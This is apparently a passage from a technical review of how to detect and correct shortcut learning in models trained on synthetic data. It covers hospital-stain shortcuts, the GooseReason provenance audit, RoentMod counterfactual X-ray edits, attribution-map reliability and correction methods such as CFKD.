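A single accuracy figure can still hide failure on most of the images in some groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to find breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals whose slides had different colours. In their data, 98 per cent of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98 per cent of the cancer images from the other. The network was 99 per cent accurate on a validation set with the same imbalance. On a test set balanced by class and hospital, it was 55.3 per cent accurate overall and 9.2 per cent accurate on the worst of the four combinations of class and hospital.

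Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either. The training set had only eight images in each of the two rare groups, and the network got all of them right, presumably by memorising them. The validation set had two images in each, so accuracy on each group could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

When the training data is synthetic, the groups should at least include one for each class and one for each kind of case the generator may have left out. Each group needs enough real test images to give a useful result. If a model's accuracy in a group is 80 per cent, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 images and about 25 with 10 images.

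### The GooseReason audit

Xin tested whether a language model uses provenance as a shortcut when every right answer is human text and every wrong answer is synthetic. The test used GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, code, science and engineering. Lu and colleagues made it for training in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. For each question, they hid an important passage in a real document and had a language model write plausible but wrong replacements. A model could therefore answer every question correctly by recognising human writing, without any reasoning.

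In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) first looked for detectable differences between the two kinds of text. Xin gave two simple classifiers five statistics about each answer that didn't depend on its meaning, such as the share of rare words, the variation in word length and the mix of parts of speech. The table gives the classifiers' AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

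| Subject | Answers | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 315,499 | 0.562 | 0.551 |
| Mathematics | 101,926 | 0.584 | 0.598 |
| STEM | 102,414 | 0.583 | 0.569 |
| Code | 111,159 | 0.416 | 0.503 |

These scores show a weak difference, but a classifier that read the text itself might have found a much stronger one.

Xin inspected ten code questions and found that the wrong answers were copies of the right one with a single change, such as > in place of <. Such similar answers would explain an AUROC of 0.5, but with so many answers, 0.416 is too far below that to be chance. One possible cause, which Xin did not test, is that answers to the same question ended up in both the training and test parts. A right answer in the test part would then have only wrong near-copies in the training part, so a flexible classifier would tend to classify it as wrong. Logistic regression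 is too simple to memorise individual answers, which would explain why it scored 0.503.

The code questions may also contain a stronger shortcut, which this test can't detect because its classifier looks at one answer at a time. If each of the three wrong answers changes a different symbol, every symbol of the right answer appears in at least three of the four options. A model could then find the right answer by choosing the most common symbol in each position.

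Xin then built a control set of only synthetic answers by having a language model paraphrase every answer, right or wrong. For code, the model changed only variable names, layout and comments, because a full paraphrase might have corrected the deliberate errors. Xin trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on the original questions and another on the same number of control questions.

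Both models took three versions of a 900-question test: the original questions, the paraphrased ones, and the paraphrased ones with one wrong answer changed back to its original wording. Xin defines the exploitation gap as

gap = accuracy on paraphrased questions − accuracy with the original wrong answer put back.

A model that relies on provenance should supposedly choose the restored answer too often, which would make its gap larger.

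| Training questions | Original test | Paraphrased test | One wrong answer restored | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% | 0.021 |
| Paraphrased | 29.9% | 23.3% | 20.7% | 0.027 |

The model trained on the original questions had the smaller gap, and Xin concludes that it had not learned to rely on the detectable difference. The two gaps correspond to about 19 and 24 questions out of 900. In STEM alone, the model trained on the original questions had the larger gap (0.063 versus 0.050), although the paper's text suggests otherwise.

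The result is weak evidence that the difference is harmless. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so neither model had learned to answer these questions well, and both scored below that on the paraphrased versions. Xin, the paper's sole author, trained each model only once, for just 60 steps, and acknowledges that a longer run could still produce the shortcut.

The gap may also measure the wrong thing, because the same language model wrote the restored answer and all the wrong answers in the original training set. If a model trained on that set had learned to treat this style as a sign of a wrong answer, it would reject the restored answer and do better, so its gap would shrink or become negative. A clearer test would use human text as a wrong answer, such as a sentence from elsewhere in the document. The audit's main contribution is its design, which first tests whether a difference is detectable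 and then whether training on it changes the model.

### Changing one property of an input

A developer can also test a finished model by changing only one property of an input and seeing whether the output changes. This is called a counterfactual test. DeGrave and colleagues did it by hand when they swapped the letters on two X-rays. A generator can make such changes to thousands of images, but it may also alter things the researchers didn't intend to change.

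*RoentMod* describes a program of the same name that edits a chest X-ray to show a chosen disease. The program partly covers the X-ray with random noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise while following a written prompt. Enough of the original remains to preserve most of the patient's anatomy. The researchers built the program from existing models without training them further.

A radiologist and a radiology resident checked 800 edited X-rays and considered 93 per cent of them realistic. For six conditions, the requested disease was visible in 89 to 99 per cent of images. The researchers dropped two others, emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared less reliably. The program often added an enlarged heart that nobody had requested, in 92 per cent of X-rays with added fluid in the lungs and in 35 to 50 per cent of those with the other conditions.

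The researchers then added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and tested four public diagnostic models. In all four, adding a disease also changed the predictions for other diseases, usually raising them. Ark+ was affected least, but adding a lung mass still raised the X-rays in its rankings for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points.

The researchers interpret this as shortcut learning, in which a model treats any sign of illness as evidence for every disease. That is plausible, but some of the changes may be justified. Fluid in the lungs often accompanies heart disease, and a model was right to report an enlarged heart where the program had added one.

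The editing may also explain part of the effect. The researchers compared edited X-rays with untouched originals, so any trace left by the program would look like an effect of the added disease. ElixrB and Ark+ both tended to report fluid in the lungs whichever disease had been added, which could happen if editing made the lungs slightly cloudy. The unwanted enlarged hearts could also have caused this. The researchers found no major difference in overall brightness, but accept that editing may have made changes people can't see.

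A better control would be to run each normal X-ray through the program with a prompt for a healthy chest and compare the result with the diseased versions, so that both images carry the program's traces. Ma and colleagues did a similar check on their own X-ray editor by having it redraw images without changing the patient's racial group.

### What retraining on edited X-rays repaired

The RoentMod researchers also trained a diagnostic model on 65,315 real X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 136,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic set consisted of healthy X-rays and versions of them with diseases added. The table compares the diagnostic model's AUROC with that of a public model trained only on real NIH X-rays. Neither model had trained on PadChest, a collection from a Spanish hospital.

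| Condition | NIH, real only | NIH, with synthetic | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

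The PadChest results are better evidence than the NIH results, because the researchers chose their training settings by testing smaller models on the whole NIH collection, including images they later used for the final test. Five of the six conditions improved on PadChest, though only hernia improved by more than 4 points. All five conditions tested on CheXpert, an American collection, improved by 1 to 6 points. Another group had trained the public model, so differences in method may explain some of these gains.

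When the researchers repeated the counterfactual test, the retrained model's predictions for other diseases changed much less. But the model now tended to underestimate other diseases when one was present, because the researchers had requested only one disease in each edited training image. This could matter for patients with several diseases. The researchers also made the training and test images with the same program, so the model may have learned how to interpret that program's edits. Making the test images with an independent program would provide a stronger test.

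### Attribution maps

The heatmaps in the medical studies were attribution maps, which score each part of an input by its influence on the model's output. Researchers often use these maps to look for shortcuts because making them requires no new data or training, but a high score doesn't mean the model learned to use that part.

The calculation helps to explain why. Integrated Gradients, a common method, starts from a baseline image, often a black one, and changes it gradually into the test image. The score for pixel *i* is

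(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × average of ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ along the way,

where *x*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the pixel's values in the test image and the baseline, and ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ is how much the output *f* changes when that pixel changes slightly. With a black baseline, a bright pixel can get a high score simply because *x*ᵢ is large, while a black pixel always scores zero, even if its darkness is the cue.

Clark and colleagues used their watermarked photographs to test five attribution methods. They divided the average attribution score inside the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was about 2 when a watermark was present and 1 when it was not, whichever photographs the network had trained on. The methods assigned the watermark even more importance in networks trained without watermarks than in the other networks.

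The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio. The training data, in which watermarks were either mostly on dogs or equally common on both animals, explained only 2 to 3 per cent. An edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, produced similar maps. The researchers conclude that attribution maps mainly reflect how much something stands out in the image (its salience) rather than how useful it is for the task.

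In another test, the researchers reversed the numbers that represent brightness, so that high values meant dark pixels. The pictures looked the same, and the networks classified them about as well as before. But with two of the five methods, a watermark now lowered the score for its area instead of raising it.

The attribution map for the horse photographs highlighted the copyright tag, which was a real shortcut, but it might well have highlighted the tag even if the network had ignored it. The same applies to the letters on DeGrave and colleagues' X-rays, where the evidence came from swapping the letters and not from the heatmaps.

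The problem may be smaller for stronger shortcuts than this experiment suggests. Relying on the watermark alone would have given 80 per cent accuracy, so the networks could improve by also using the animals. Training had a small but consistent effect across all five methods, which suggests that the maps contain some information about what a network has learned.

Attribution maps are probably least useful for finding faint generator traces. A faint checkerboard pattern across a whole image has no particular location, so a map could fail to show it even if the model depended on it.

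### Correcting a shortcut

Delzer and Bender compared five methods for correcting networks that had already learned a shortcut. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO gives more weight during training to the groups the network does worst on. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that represents the shortcut and removes it. RR-ClArC retrains the network to be less sensitive to that direction.

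The remaining method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), generates counterexamples. An image editor changes each training image until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then decides whether the class has really changed. Suppose a network has learned to associate dark watermarks with smiling. To make it answer "smiling" for a picture of someone who isn't, the editor might darken only the watermark. The teacher rejects the new answer, and CFKD adds the edited picture to the training set with the label "not smiling".

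The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut. The networks trained on 800 images, except for those in the last row, which trained on about 1,200.

| Task (shortcut) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
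| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer (hospital), both classes unbalanced | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer (hospital), one class unbalanced | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicle type (follicle size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best in six of the nine tests, including two not shown here, but it made no difference in one of the cancer tests. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images from the original training set, and only 32 of them in most tests.

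Both researchers also helped write *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), which presents CFKD. The CFKD scores for that paper's five tasks are identical in the later study, so the later study is not independent confirmation. The DFR scores differ between the two papers by up to 9 points, in either direction, which suggests that small differences between methods mean little.

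Bender and colleagues also tested whether the teacher's judgement mattered or whether any additional images would help. The network did no better than guessing when the teacher answered at random, but it improved with a human teacher. Adding random variations from the same kind of image generator, without a teacher, helped in only two of the five tasks. However, the teacher in most tests was another network trained on data without the shortcut, and a developer who had such data could train on it directly.

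The choice of editor also matters: with one alternative, the network in the square test stayed at 51.1 per cent instead of rising to 94.5. The edited images could also introduce a provenance shortcut like the one described in *From Fake to Real*, because a dark watermark usually goes with "not smiling" in edited pictures and "smiling" in originals. The improvement on unedited test images suggests this was not a serious problem here.

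All the methods except CFKD require knowing which training images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these images by grouping similar attribution maps, a technique called SpRAy, but got usable groups in only five of the nine tests. SpRAy worked best when the shortcut was the brightness of the background. In one cancer test, it grouped images by whether they had a black bar instead of by hospital, which fits Clark and colleagues' finding about salience.

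This is less of a problem when the suspected shortcut is provenance, because developers normally know which images they generated. They can use the less demanding methods if each class has both real and synthetic images. If one class is entirely synthetic and the other entirely real, as in the hospital example, the synthetic class has no real images to give more weight to. Bender and colleagues report that CFKD still works when a shortcut matches the class perfectly, but they tested this with background brightness and watermarks, not generator traces.

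### Using the known origin of each image region

In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) try to keep a network from learning a shortcut during training. A program that makes a synthetic image can often record where each part came from. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one photograph onto another. If the rectangle shows a dog and the rest shows a cat, only the rectangle should affect the network's score for "dog".

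Let *M* be 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside, and let ∇*f*_dog and ∇*f*_cat show how much the two scores change when each pixel changes. The method adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

|(1 − *M*) ∇*f*_dog + *M* ∇*f*_cat|².

The penalty is large if changing the cat's pixels affects the score for "dog", or if changing the dog's pixels affects the score for "cat". For a photograph with an edited background, the program compares the image before and after editing, and the penalty discourages the network from using pixels that changed a lot. This requires no human labelling. Nagano and colleagues report that it helped networks classify images, locate objects and recognise actions from the movement of people's joints.

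The method can keep a network from relying on an artificial background, but it probably can't remove a generator trace from the object. If a decoder leaves a faint pattern over the whole image, the pattern is also in the pixels the network is supposed to use. The penalty also covers only very small changes to a pixel, so a network could still respond to larger ones.

### Choosing tests by cost

The order below is approximate, because labelling real images can cost more than training a small model.

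| Test, from cheapest to most expensive | What a developer needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | The trained model and some images | Places to look for a shortcut |
| Two-sample classifier test | Real and synthetic examples | Whether the two kinds of data differ detectably |
| Real test set, with results for each group | Labelled real examples kept separate | How well the model works, and for which cases |
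| Counterfactual test | A reliable editor, a control for its traces and experts to check the images | Whether the model responds to a particular property |
| Four-way comparison | Two trained models and labelled data of both kinds | Whether synthetic data can replace real data, and the likely fault if it can't |
| Retraining on a control set | A copy of the data without the suspected cue, and several training runs | Whether that cue caused the model's behaviour |

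A developer who can afford only one of these tests should use the real test set, because only it directly measures how well the planned model will work. If the model does well in every group, finding out whether it also responds to a harmless trace is less urgent. If it does badly in some groups, the developer may be able to use the cheaper tests to work out what to change before paying for retraining.

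Retraining gives the strongest evidence about a cause, but only with enough runs. Suppose accuracy varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run on each dataset, as in Xin's audit, the developer can't distinguish a difference of less than about 5.5 points from chance. Detecting a true difference of 2 points four times out of five would take about 16 runs on each dataset.
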